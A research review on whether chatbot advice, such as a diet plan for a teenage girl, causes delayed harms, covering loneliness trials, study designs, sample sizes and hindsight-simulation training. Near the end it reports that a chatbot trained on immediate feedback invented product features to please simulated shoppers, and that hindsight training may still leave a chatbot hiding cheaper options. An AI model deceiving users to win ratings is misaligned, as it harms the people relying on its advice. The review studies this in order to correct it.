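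This is the strongest evidence so far that people can like chatbot conversations that leave them worse off. The effect may still be small, since a trial with about 6,000 people in each group can detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, which most people wouldn't notice in themselves. The treatment group also had to talk about personal matters every day, so some of the harm may have come from dwelling on their problems, and writing in a diary might have had the same effect.

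Other researchers have given the control group an activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a trial in which Li and colleagues assigned 296 first-term university students to text a chatbot, text a fellow student or keep a brief journal for two weeks. According to Osmonbekov, loneliness fell among students who texted a randomly chosen peer, but not among those who texted a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend. The benefit apparently depended on the texting partner being human.

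A chatbot can still help if it encourages people to connect with each other. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or writing in a journal. They randomly assigned 486 American students to use it at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. At the end, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list. Their loneliness also fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose slightly. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

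Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it. The students also knew whether they had the app, so their expectations may explain some of the improvement. The trial is still useful evidence that a chatbot's design matters, because an app that recommends time with other people apparently did not affect loneliness the way daily personal conversations with a chatbot did in France.

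Only one of these trials measured a health behaviour with devices instead of questionnaires. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without an AI coach, and tracked their activity with wearables. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly that it was doing them good, but they did not clearly exercise more than people without the coach. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the coach would have looked much more effective if judged only by time in the app and people's own impressions.

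### Following users for a year

The two longest studies surveyed people about chatbots they were already using. Because nobody assigned the chatbots, these studies have the same problems of confounding and reverse causation as the cohort studies of dieting.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over 12 months. Increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

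In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They surveyed 439 of them again an average of 362.5 days later. Heavy users tended to remain so. People who used the chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower well-being than expected from their first answers, and they also spent less time with other people in person.

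The link from early use to later well-being was very weak. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being a year later through continued use. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so people may have kept using the chatbots because they were unhappy.

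Losing participants is a serious problem even after one year. Most of the people who dropped out of the Character.AI study could not be traced because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Participants who returned had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but the adjustment cannot show what happened to the heavy users who left.

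Researchers can use public posts to track changes in people's mood without asking them to return for surveys. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot, with posts by similar people. Over time, the Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. If someone stops posting, however, researchers can't tell from the posts whether that person has recovered, become ill or lost interest in Reddit.

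### Very little evidence about teenagers or eating

The people in these studies were overwhelmingly adults. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on teenagers and called the longitudinal evidence on mood and anxiety "especially limited". It describes one study that followed Chinese adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. When a survey finds that troubled teenagers use chatbots more, their troubles may therefore have led to the chatbot use, rather than the reverse.

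There have been school trials, but the one on maths tutoring in Turkey measured exam scores. Research on college students, who are closer to school age, gives mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more social anxiety, which predicted more loneliness. But feeling supported also directly predicted slightly less loneliness. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for studies that follow young users and record their symptoms, their chatbot use and whether they get treatment.

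Evidence on eating is even scarcer. Nagata and colleagues mention a link between AI use and the risk of eating disorders, but caution that most of the research they reviewed surveyed people at a single point in time. The French trial counted meals eaten alone, but as a sign of isolation. Luettgau and colleagues let participants discuss their health with the chatbot and measured their general well-being afterwards, so they could have missed someone who started a harmful diet on the chatbot's advice but still felt well three weeks later.

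### The studies compared

The table lists the studies in order of follow-up time.

| Study | Size | Exposure | Follow-up | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Daily relationship advice | 5 days | Closeness, willingness to take advice | Both rose in all groups; personalisation mattered little |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | Daily chatbot, human peer or journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Fell with a human peer, not with a chatbot |
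| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation | 2–3 weeks | Following advice, well-being | 75.6% followed advice (control 59.5%); no lasting difference in well-being |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 12 conversations | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social life | 5.51 with sycophantic AI, 5.70 with neutral AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Conversation every weekday | 4 weeks | Attachment, emotional health | More attachment to warmer AI; no difference in health |
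| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Daily ChatGPT use | 4 weeks | Loneliness, dependence | No significant effect of assigned version; heavier users did worse |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | Daily personal conversation | 4 weeks | Loneliness, life satisfaction | Lonelier and less satisfied than people who carried on as usual |
| Jörke and colleagues | 54 | Exercise app with or without AI coach | 4 weeks | Physical activity | Rose in both groups; no clear advantage from the AI |
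| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | Well-being app | 6 weeks | Positive feelings, loneliness | Small improvements; none in depression or anxiety |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 of 1,182 | Own use of Character.AI | About 12 months | Well-being | Slightly lower with sustained use |
| Folk and Dunn | 979 of 2,149 | Own social use of chatbots | 12 months | Loneliness, social connection | More loneliness on one measure, no effect on the other |

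In nearly all the trials, the follow-up ended when the chatbot use did. The main exception is the advice trial, which followed up with participants two to three weeks after a single conversation. Kirk and colleagues also questioned a separate group of 1,506 people a month after a single conversation, and found that the chatbot's warmth had no effect on their emotional or social health. The other trials measured how people fared while they were still using a chatbot, so they can't detect an effect that begins after people stop.

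The evidence is also ageing, since three of the larger trials used GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers.

### What a null result after three weeks can rule out

A null result means the groups did not differ by more than chance could explain. The confidence interval shows how much harm the result rules out. In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, the interval for the effect on emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. A fall of 0.05 would move the average person from the 50th to the 48th percentile. Warmth is therefore unlikely to have done much harm on average within four weeks, at least to British adults.

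The average result does not rule out serious harm to a minority. If the warmer chatbots had made one person in 25 worse by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have fallen by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the interval.

Counting the people who get much worse can reveal this kind of harm, but only if the groups are large enough. The advice trial had nine equal groups, so only about 256 people were in the control condition. If 7% of them would get worse in any case, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% among people who received advice. It would probably have missed the harm if the advice had hurt one person in 50.

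Early measurements can also overstate lasting harm. The people who discussed a problem felt worse than the others at first, but not three weeks later. A study that stops at three weeks can't show whether any remaining effect is temporary or permanent.

The biggest limitation for dieting advice is that most eating disorders would appear after the first three weeks. Suppose a trial compared 1,000 girls on a moderate diet plan with 1,000 who didn't diet. If the Victorian figures reflect cause and effect, there would again be about 25 new eating disorders among the dieters within a year, and at most two among the others. If the dieters' cases were spread evenly over the year, an average of only 1.4 would appear in the first three weeks (25 × 3/52).

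With groups of this size, the usual statistical test would find a significant difference only if there were about six cases in one group and none in the other. The chance of that many cases in three weeks is below 1%. At three weeks, the trial would almost certainly find no significant difference, even though the plan would make about 23 girls ill by the end of the year.

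## What kind of study could detect a harm years after deployment?

A study could detect a late harm by randomly assigning users to two kinds of answer and following everyone's health for several years. The main difficulty is size, since each group may need from a few thousand to nearly two million girls, depending on how common the illness is and how many users act on the advice. Studies without random assignment can be quicker and smaller, but they make it hard to separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a girl's reasons for asking.

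Developers rarely monitor users' psychological outcomes systematically after release, and most monitoring focuses on acute dangers such as suicidal content, according to *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), which proposes a standard for AI in healthcare. Experiments on online platforms are also short, typically lasting between three days and three months according to Sigerson and colleagues, though at least seven platforms have tested single features for three months or more.

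### Keeping some users on the old behaviour

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old behaviour after everyone else gets the new one. Suppose a chatbot asks 15-year-olds why they want to lose weight before it offers a plan, and the developer wants it to write a moderate plan immediately instead. The holdout would keep getting the question for three years, and researchers would then compare the number of new eating disorders in the two groups.

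Random assignment rules out confounding and reverse causation, but the comparison still depends on users staying in their groups, one group's answers not reaching the other, and researchers detecting illnesses equally well in both. Researchers also have to count every girl in her assigned group, even if she ignored the plan or moved to another chatbot. Counting only the girls who followed the plan would reintroduce confounding, because girls who stick to a diet differ from girls who give up.

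### How many girls the study needs

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the risk of illness with the old behaviour and p₂ the risk with the new one. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

In the Victorian cohort, 21.8 girls per 1,000 developed an eating disorder each year, so p₁ is 0.0218. If the new behaviour raised that by 20%, p₂ would be 0.02616, and the study would need about 19,300 girls per group. The expected number of cases would be 421 in one group and 505 in the other.

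This assumes that the 20% rise applies to everyone in the group. If only one girl in ten acts on the advice, the average rise is 2%, and the study needs about 1.8 million girls per group. The difference between the risks is squared in the formula, so detecting an effect a tenth the size takes nearly a hundred times as many people. A developer can avoid much of this increase by randomising girls when they ask for a diet plan, which leaves out the users who would never see one.

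| Participants and follow-up | Risk with the old behaviour | Assumed rise | Girls per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All girls, 1 year | 2.2% | 20% | 19,300 |
| All girls, 1 year, one in ten acts on the advice | 2.2% | 2% | 1.8 million |
| All girls, 3 years | 6.4% | 20% every year | 6,600 |
| All girls, 3 years | 6.4% | 20% in the first year only | 56,000 |
| Young women with concerns about their bodies, 3 years | 17.4% | 20% | 2,000 |

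Longer follow-up reduces the number of participants a study needs only if the harm continues. If the advice causes extra cases in the first year and none afterwards, the cases from later years are unrelated to it and make the difference between the groups harder to detect. Researchers should therefore decide in advance to analyse each year separately as well as the total.

The last row uses the risk that Yamamiya and Stice observed in trials of body-image programmes. A study of people at high risk can be much smaller, but its result may not apply to other users, and its participants need the most careful supervision.

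All these figures assume that researchers find every case. The Victorian researchers used repeated questionnaires to look for partial eating disorders, and many of the girls who had one may never have seen a doctor about it. If a study relied on medical records that contained only a quarter of the cases, the 19,300 would become about 79,000.

The two groups don't have to be the same size. A developer could give the new behaviour to nearly everyone and compare them with a small holdout. The holdout would still need about 8,800 girls for the study to detect a 20% rise within a year, however large the other group was.

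### Staggered release and random encouragement

Developers that do not want to keep anyone on an old version for years can stagger the release, introducing the new behaviour in a few randomly chosen regions first and in the others later. Researchers then compare regions that have the new behaviour with regions that do not have it yet. If the developer did not choose the order at random, researchers also have to assume that illness would have risen or fallen at the same pace in every region without the new behaviour.

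A staggered release can detect only harms that appear before the last region gets the new behaviour. If the rollout takes six months, then three years after it starts, girls in the first region have had the new diet advice available for 36 months and girls in the last region for 30. The study could reveal a rise in binge eating that appears within months, but it would be poor at revealing an illness that takes years to develop.

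Random encouragement leaves the choice to the user. Suppose every girl can switch on a guided mode, in which the chatbot asks about her health before it discusses food, and a random half of them are invited to try it. Sixty percent of the invited girls use it, compared with 30% of the others. A year later, 20 per 1,000 of the invited girls have fallen ill, compared with 23 per 1,000 of the others, so the invitation prevented 3 illnesses per 1,000 girls. It led an extra 30% of the girls to use the guided mode, so the mode prevented about 10 illnesses per 1,000 (3 / 0.3) among those who used it because they were invited.

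The division is valid only if the invitation affects health solely by getting girls to use the guided mode, and if it doesn't cause any girl to avoid the mode. An invitation that mentioned eating disorders might break the first condition by directly changing how a girl eats. The study would also need about 11 times as many girls as one that could assign the mode directly (1 / 0.3²). The design suits only options that experts expect to be protective, since no one should encourage randomly chosen teenagers to diet.

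### Linking conversations to health records

A cohort study would track the advice that teenage girls receive from an AI in ordinary use. The girls would agree to let researchers read their conversations and consult their health records, and the researchers would compare later illness among those who had received different kinds of advice.

Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, proposes a similar approach for mental health crises linked to chatbots. Clinicians would file short reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Researchers would ideally link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. The aim is to move from "anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". Participants could also join experiments comparing chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy.

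A study of diet advice would have to enrol girls before any of them fell ill, because patients' transcripts can show what the chatbot wrote to them but not how often it wrote the same thing to girls who stayed well.

The comparison assumes that researchers have measured every important way the groups differed beforehand. A girl who gets a plan may have asked more insistently than a girl who gets questions, and her insistence may be an early symptom. The girls who consent also differ from those who refuse, because the girls most anxious to hide their dieting are probably the least willing to hand over their conversations.

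### Starting from girls who are already ill

A case-control study starts with people who already have a diagnosis. For example, researchers recruit girls who have recently developed an eating disorder and similar girls who have not, and compare how many in each group had earlier received a diet plan from a chatbot.

A case-control study can need far fewer participants than a cohort study. Suppose 10% of the healthy girls had received a plan. If a plan doubled the odds of illness, about 18% of the patients would have received one, and 280 patients and 280 healthy girls would be enough to detect the difference. A cohort study would have to follow about 12,800 girls for a year to find 280 cases. But if a plan raised the odds by only 20%, the case-control study would need about 4,900 girls in each group.

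The healthy girls must come from the same population as the patients, meaning they would have gone to the same clinics if they had fallen ill. Patients may also search their memories harder for a cause than the healthy girls do, so researchers should use saved conversations instead of recollections. Reverse causation is harder to deal with, because a girl who asked for a plan may not be able to say whether she was already ill when she asked.

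Clinics would also have to know which patients used chatbots. *Technological folie à deux*, an article on chatbots and mental health, calls for clinicians to ask about chatbot use in their assessments. Adding a question at intake would take little effort and would give researchers initial data for a case-control study.

### Imitating a trial with existing data

Researchers who can't run a trial can write down the trial they would have liked to run and then follow its protocol as closely as existing data allow. They call this target trial emulation. *Target Trial Emulation and the TARGET Guideline* lists the parts they have to specify, which for diet advice could look like this:

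| Part of the protocol | For diet advice |
|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Girls aged 13 to 17 asking for a weight-loss plan for the first time, with no earlier sign of an eating disorder |
| What is compared | A moderate plan straight away, or questions first |
| Assignment | Random in the ideal trial; in the data, whatever the chatbot happened to write |
| Follow-up | From the first answer until three years later |
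| Outcome | A new eating disorder |
| Contrast | The difference in risk between girls who got each kind of first answer |

Writing this down prevents some serious mistakes. For instance, if researchers defined the plan group as girls who asked for revisions over three months, they would leave out anyone who fell ill and stopped in the first month, and the plan would look safer than it was. Such errors are common. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) reports that of 200 observational studies of drugs published in 2022, 70% had at least one bias that came from the design.

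A chatbot bases its answer only on the conversation, whatever it remembers about the user, and its settings, and the developer could in principle give researchers all of these. Medical data are less complete, because a doctor may recommend a diet based on something she sees in the patient's face and no database records it. Models also choose their words partly at random, so two girls who type nearly the same request can get different answers by chance. Comparing such girls would come closer to a real trial than most medical data allow, but only for the first answer, because everything a girl types afterwards may be a reaction to it.

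Target trial emulation has a mixed record. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compared emulations with real trials and reports "cautious optimism", finding emulations most useful when they closely imitate the trial. In *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, Vart (2026) objects even to the word "emulation", because observational data can't reproduce random assignment or blinding. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) treats the results as hypotheses to confirm when no trial exists to check them against. No such trial exists yet for diet plans from chatbots.

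### What drug safety learned from DES

Doctors in the United States prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women from 1940 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage. A randomised trial found in 1953 that it didn't work, but *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* reports that people overlooked the result because the theory behind the drug was so widely accepted. In 1971, researchers linked DES to a rare cancer of the vagina and cervix in a small group of young women whose mothers had taken it.

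The National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer* puts the daughters' risk of this cancer at about 40 times the normal risk, yet only about 1 in 1,000 of them developed it. A study that followed 1,000 exposed daughters would have found about one case on average. The link was much easier to see by starting with patients and checking whether they had been exposed. If half of all young women had been exposed, about 40 of every 41 patients would have been exposed.

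Eating disorders provide no such clue because they are far more common than this cancer and have many causes. If half of all girls had received a plan that raised their risk by 20%, about 55 of every 100 patients would have received one, and no doctor could notice that difference in her own clinic.

DES also caused more common harms, which only long-term comparisons could measure. By age 45, 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15% of unexposed women, and 53% had delivered a baby prematurely, compared with 18%. The institute began its long-term follow-up study in 1992, more than half a century after the first prescriptions, and the study covers over 21,000 mothers, daughters and sons. Between 5 and 10 million Americans were exposed, but in most cases it may now be impossible to confirm whether a particular woman took DES, because the medical records are gone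 and companies sold the drug under dozens of names. A developer that deletes its logs, or can't tell which of its customers' products used which model, would leave later researchers with the same problem.

### Spontaneous reports and active surveillance

Drug regulators collect spontaneous reports from doctors and patients who suspect that a drug has caused harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's version, the Yellow Card scheme, to mental health harms from AI. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses a similar collection of 185 reports. Most involved ChatGPT, but the researchers point out that this may only reflect its market share. Because the reports don't record how many people use each product, they can't show whether one is more dangerous than another.

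They also depend on someone suspecting the product, which is much more likely when a person suddenly develops a delusion about a chatbot than when an eating disorder begins years after the chatbot's advice.

In active surveillance, researchers look for harms before anyone suspects them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs Sentinel, a network of health insurance databases in which researchers can look up everyone who received a drug and count their health outcomes. In October 2025, the Sentinel Initiative listed 138.7 million people with both medical and drug coverage, as well as 25.2 billion pharmacy dispensings.

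A single report can start an inquiry. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes a published case of severe low blood sugar in an infant taking nadolol, a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to examine how often this happened to children taking beta-blockers, and then approved a label change.

Even this system has trouble with late harms. Between 2022 and 2024, Sentinel couldn't examine 25 safety concerns partly because the observation period was too short. When data on the outcome itself was missing, the outcome was usually cancer. Sentinel couldn't examine nine concerns partly because insurers have no record of medicines people buy without a prescription. Diet advice from a chatbot would be hard to study for both reasons. Sentinel might contain the girl's diagnosis, but it wouldn't show that she had used a chatbot.

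| A prescription drug usually has | A diet plan from a chatbot has |
|---|---|
| A prescriber who examines the patient and notes the reason | Only what the girl types |
| A named product, a dose and a start date | A conversation with a model that may change before the next one |
| A pharmacy entry in her insurance records | A log at the developer, with no link to her health records |
| A doctor who knows about it when symptoms appear | A doctor who may never ask |

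The chatbot's log contains the whole plan, so in that respect it is better than a pharmacy entry, which shows only that she collected the pills.

### When the model, the product and the friends all change

No model is likely to stay in use throughout a three-year study. Stanford HAI's *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI*, which reports on a policy workshop, warns that rapid updates soon make safety findings outdated. Sigerson and colleagues describe a related problem in long experiments, where the company keeps improving what it is testing and so measures the effect of a series of changes.

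The best solution is to randomise a rule instead of a model. A rule such as "Ask about her reasons and her health before you write a diet plan" can stay the same across six generations of models, and both groups can get each new model on the same day. Researchers would have to check that every version follows the rule. If a new model followed it only 70% of the time, the difference between the groups would shrink to 70% of its full size, and the study would need about twice as many girls (1 / 0.7²).

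Users who switch products have the same effect. A girl whose chatbot asks questions can get a plan from a competitor in a minute. If 30% of her group did so, the study would again have to double in size. Researchers should ask participants whether they use other chatbots, but keep those who switch in their original groups.

Exposure is also hard to define, because conversations can't be measured in doses. Researchers could count plans, messages or weeks of use, but the number of messages partly depends on how the chatbot answered. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) therefore recommends separating what the system did, how people used it and what happened to them. Participants in a workshop on measuring chatbot harms, summarised in the Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety*, similarly wanted a clearer classification of harms, more standardised measurement,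 and a distinction between harmful outcomes and the mechanisms that produce them.

Software can help record what the system did. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors that a team at Microsoft built for eight risky behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or encouraging a user to replace human relationships. A classifier that needs little compute first picks out suspicious answers, and a language model then judges those. The best version found 76% of the behaviours that a human annotator had marked, and 86% of its detections were right, so for every 100 answers that contained a behaviour, it would find 76 and wrongly flag about 12 others. None of the eight behaviours concerns food, so a study of diet advice would need a new detector. Akpinar and colleagues measure risk because a developer's usage data doesn't include the outcomes. Researchers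 could use a detector to identify who received which advice, but they would still have to find out separately who fell ill.

Finally, friends share advice. If a girl in the questions-first group copies her classmate's plan, the groups become more alike and the harm looks smaller. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a medical trial, shows how to measure this kind of spillover. It randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed one, then gave a chatbot to a random half of the exposed doctors' patients. Comparing the other half with the unexposed doctors' patients reveals any indirect effect, because neither group had the chatbot but only the first saw doctors who were also treating chatbot users. The researchers also used medical records to follow patients for three months after the experiment ended.

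Schools could take the place of doctors, and randomising whole schools would keep most friends in the same group. But pupils at one school resemble each other, so each additional pupil provides less information. The required number of girls grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of girls per school and ρ measures how alike girls at the same school are. With 100 girls per school and a ρ of 0.01, the factor is about 2, so the three-year study would need about 13,100 girls per group instead of 6,600.

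### Consent, privacy and the duty to step in

Researchers who study minors normally need a parent's permission as well as the child's own agreement, but a girl who diets in secret won't join a study if her parents would find out about the diet as a result. Researchers can reduce this problem by enrolling teenagers in a general study of chatbots and health before any of them asks about weight, so that joining reveals nothing about a girl's eating. The consent form should say that the chatbot may answer some health questions in one of two ways, both of which experts consider acceptable. Researchers can leave the details until afterwards, so that participants don't change their behaviour in response.

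Health records and conversations about food are both highly sensitive, and a transcript can identify a girl even without her name. Morrin recommends using as little data as possible, storing identities separately and letting researchers work only in secure environments. For example, an independent body could replace each name with a code. The developer would send that body the code and the kind of answer the girl received, and the health service would send the code and any diagnosis. The researchers would see the kind of advice each girl received and whether she had fallen ill, but not her name or conversations.

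Researchers have to act if they see that a girl is in danger. Before the study starts, they should agree on which questionnaire scores or messages will lead a clinician to contact her and, if necessary, her parents, and they should tell participants about this limit to confidentiality. The clinician should not know which group she is in. Early help may hide part of the difference between the groups by preventing illnesses. Researchers can allow for this by counting a girl as a case as soon as she crosses the agreed threshold.

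Someone independent should also monitor the overall outcomes. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* considers a hypothetical mental health service for people aged 13 to 25 with more than a million monthly users. It places the service in its highest risk category and recommends adverse-event reporting and regular audits, with independent oversight for services that reach many people. In a trial of diet advice, an independent committee should be able to stop the trial if one group does clearly worse, as happened with the heart drugs.

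A developer should not withhold a new model from the holdout group if it has good reason to think the model is safer. For example, a model that is better at recognising suicidal users should go to everyone at once. But specialists disagree about whether a model should give a 15-year-old a moderate diet plan or ask her questions first, and as long as they do, a trial can compare the two without knowingly giving either group worse care. The trial should not include a strict plan that provides far less food than she needs.

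### A trial for the 15-year-old's diet plan

The best design for this case is a randomised trial of one rule, starting when a girl asks for a plan. It should take place in a country where most people's health records are in one national system, so that researchers can still follow girls who move or change doctors.

1. A university and the developer enrol girls aged 13 to 17, with their parents' permission, before any of them asks about weight. Girls who already show signs of an eating disorder are offered care and don't take part.
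2. When a participant first asks for a weight-loss plan, the software randomly assigns her to get a moderate plan straight away or to answer questions about her reasons and health first. In the second group, the chatbot writes a plan only if her answers raise no concern.
3. She keeps the same rule for three years, through every change of model.
4. Researchers send her a questionnaire about eating every six months and interview anyone with a worrying score. Health records fill some of the gaps when girls stop replying.
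5. The main result is the share of girls in each group who develop an eating disorder, with a separate count for each year.

Many of the participants will already be dieting or about to start, so the Victorian rate for moderate dieters, 2.5% a year, is a reasonable guess at their risk. Some girls in the second group will eventually get a plan, and some in the first will ignore theirs. Both will shrink the difference between the groups, so the trial should be able to detect a rise of only 10%. That requires about 22,000 girls per group with complete data, or about 63,000 in total if 30% drop out. Even more have to enrol because some will never ask for a plan. That is very large by the standards of medical trials, but OpenAI alone has more than a billion weekly users.

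The university should keep the list of who was in which group, and ask for permission to consult the health records for at least ten more years. That would cost little and let researchers check for harms nobody had thought of when the trial began.

Even if the same share of girls fell ill in both groups, the trial would rule out an increase of more than about five illnesses per 1,000 girls over three years.

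## How can a model be trained against a harm whose signal comes too late?

A developer can replace the late signal with something available now, such as a simulation of the consequences, a rule drawn from earlier research or a prediction of the outcome. These substitutes can catch only harms that someone already suspects. Simulation worked well in experiments on shopping advice, where it was easy to check whether customers got what they needed. For a diet plan, the simulation's result depends on whether its builders believe that dieting causes illness.

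### A reward today for a benefit that comes later

Training needs a score for each answer soon after the model writes it, but what matters is how the user fares afterwards. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the user's utility as a sum over what follows the conversation:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), for t from k to k + N

The conversation ends at time *k*, and the sum runs *N* steps beyond it. At each step, *s* is the state of the world, *a* is what the user does, and *r* is how good this is for her, given her own preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

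The choice of γ strongly affects how much late harms count. If each step is a month and γ is 0.95, a month of illness three years from now counts 16% as much as one today (0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16). If γ is 0.99, it counts 70% as much.

Nobody can calculate this sum when the conversation ends, so someone has to estimate it. Liang and colleagues distinguish two estimates:

- **Foresight value** is the utility a person expects, given what she believes after the conversation.
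- **Hindsight value** is the utility expected under a separate model of the world, which the developer can shield from what the chatbot said.

Immediate feedback measures foresight value, which is how good the user expects the result to be, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. If a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that its plan is safe and will make her happier, she expects a better result and rates the same plan more highly. Training on her ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations.

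Hindsight feedback is a judgement that someone makes after seeing an answer's real or simulated consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that such judgements approach those of a fully informed judge as the hindsight gets longer. The largest possible error shrinks in proportion to γᴺ⁺¹, where N is the number of time steps the judge sees and γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If the developer cares about the distant future, γ is close to 1 and the error shrinks slowly. With monthly steps and a γ of 0.99, a judge who sees the first three months could still miss up to 96% of the largest possible difference between two answers. After three years, the figure is 69%.

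### How hindsight simulation works

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and it exposes people to harm. Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation:

1. The chatbot answers a simulated user's questions.
2. The simulated user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A language model acting as the world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature the user needed.
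4. A judge, who can be a person or another language model, compares two such episodes with their outcomes and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

The researchers tried this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each episode, the user chose one of three options or none. Each option had a price and eight features, which only the chatbot could see. The user had one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as the user, the world model and the judge. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

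Each decision's score was its true utility. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1. Choosing a suitable option scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when the cheapest was $1,000 scored 0.8.

The table shows the shopping results for the 7-billion-parameter model under two common training algorithms. PPO trains a reward model, which then scores new answers from the chatbot. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the recorded choices. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

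| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell to −0.71, which means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The chatbot had learned to invent features. It told one customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

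Simulated hindsight made true utility positive, though low. Under PPO, it was 0.18, and still 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter model, a weaker simulator, simulated the outcomes itself.

### What real shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans online. Each got a shopping task with a fixed requirement and consulted one of two chatbots, both based on the 8-billion-parameter model. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

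| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those could not have told which chatbot was better. This is good evidence that people's judgement improves once they see a consequence. However, the study took about five minutes, and participants learned the truth about a product almost immediately.

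Even in shopping, hindsight missed some harm, because simulated customers found out only about the item they had bought. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended one for $950 and said it was the only suitable model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer got the right racks and so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. In a version with full hindsight, the judge also learned about the options the customer had not chosen, but a girl's health record can't show how she would have fared with different advice.

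### Running the diet plan through two simulators

The simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but to simulate the results of a diet plan, it needs an assumption about how dieting affects people. Simulated tests also rely on such assumptions.

Suppose a developer simulates 1,000 girls who ask for a weight-loss plan. The developer simulates each girl twice, once with a chatbot that immediately writes a moderate plan and once with a chatbot that first asks about her reasons and health. In this example, 700 girls diet in both simulations, and the immediate plan persuades another 100 to diet.

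In the first simulator, dieting causes the difference between the Victorian risks (1 in 40 a year for moderate dieters, under 1 in 500 for non-dieters). The second follows Stice, so the same girls fall ill whichever answer they get.

| Average number of girls who fall ill within a year | Plan straight away | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator 1: dieting causes illness | 20.4 | 18.1 |
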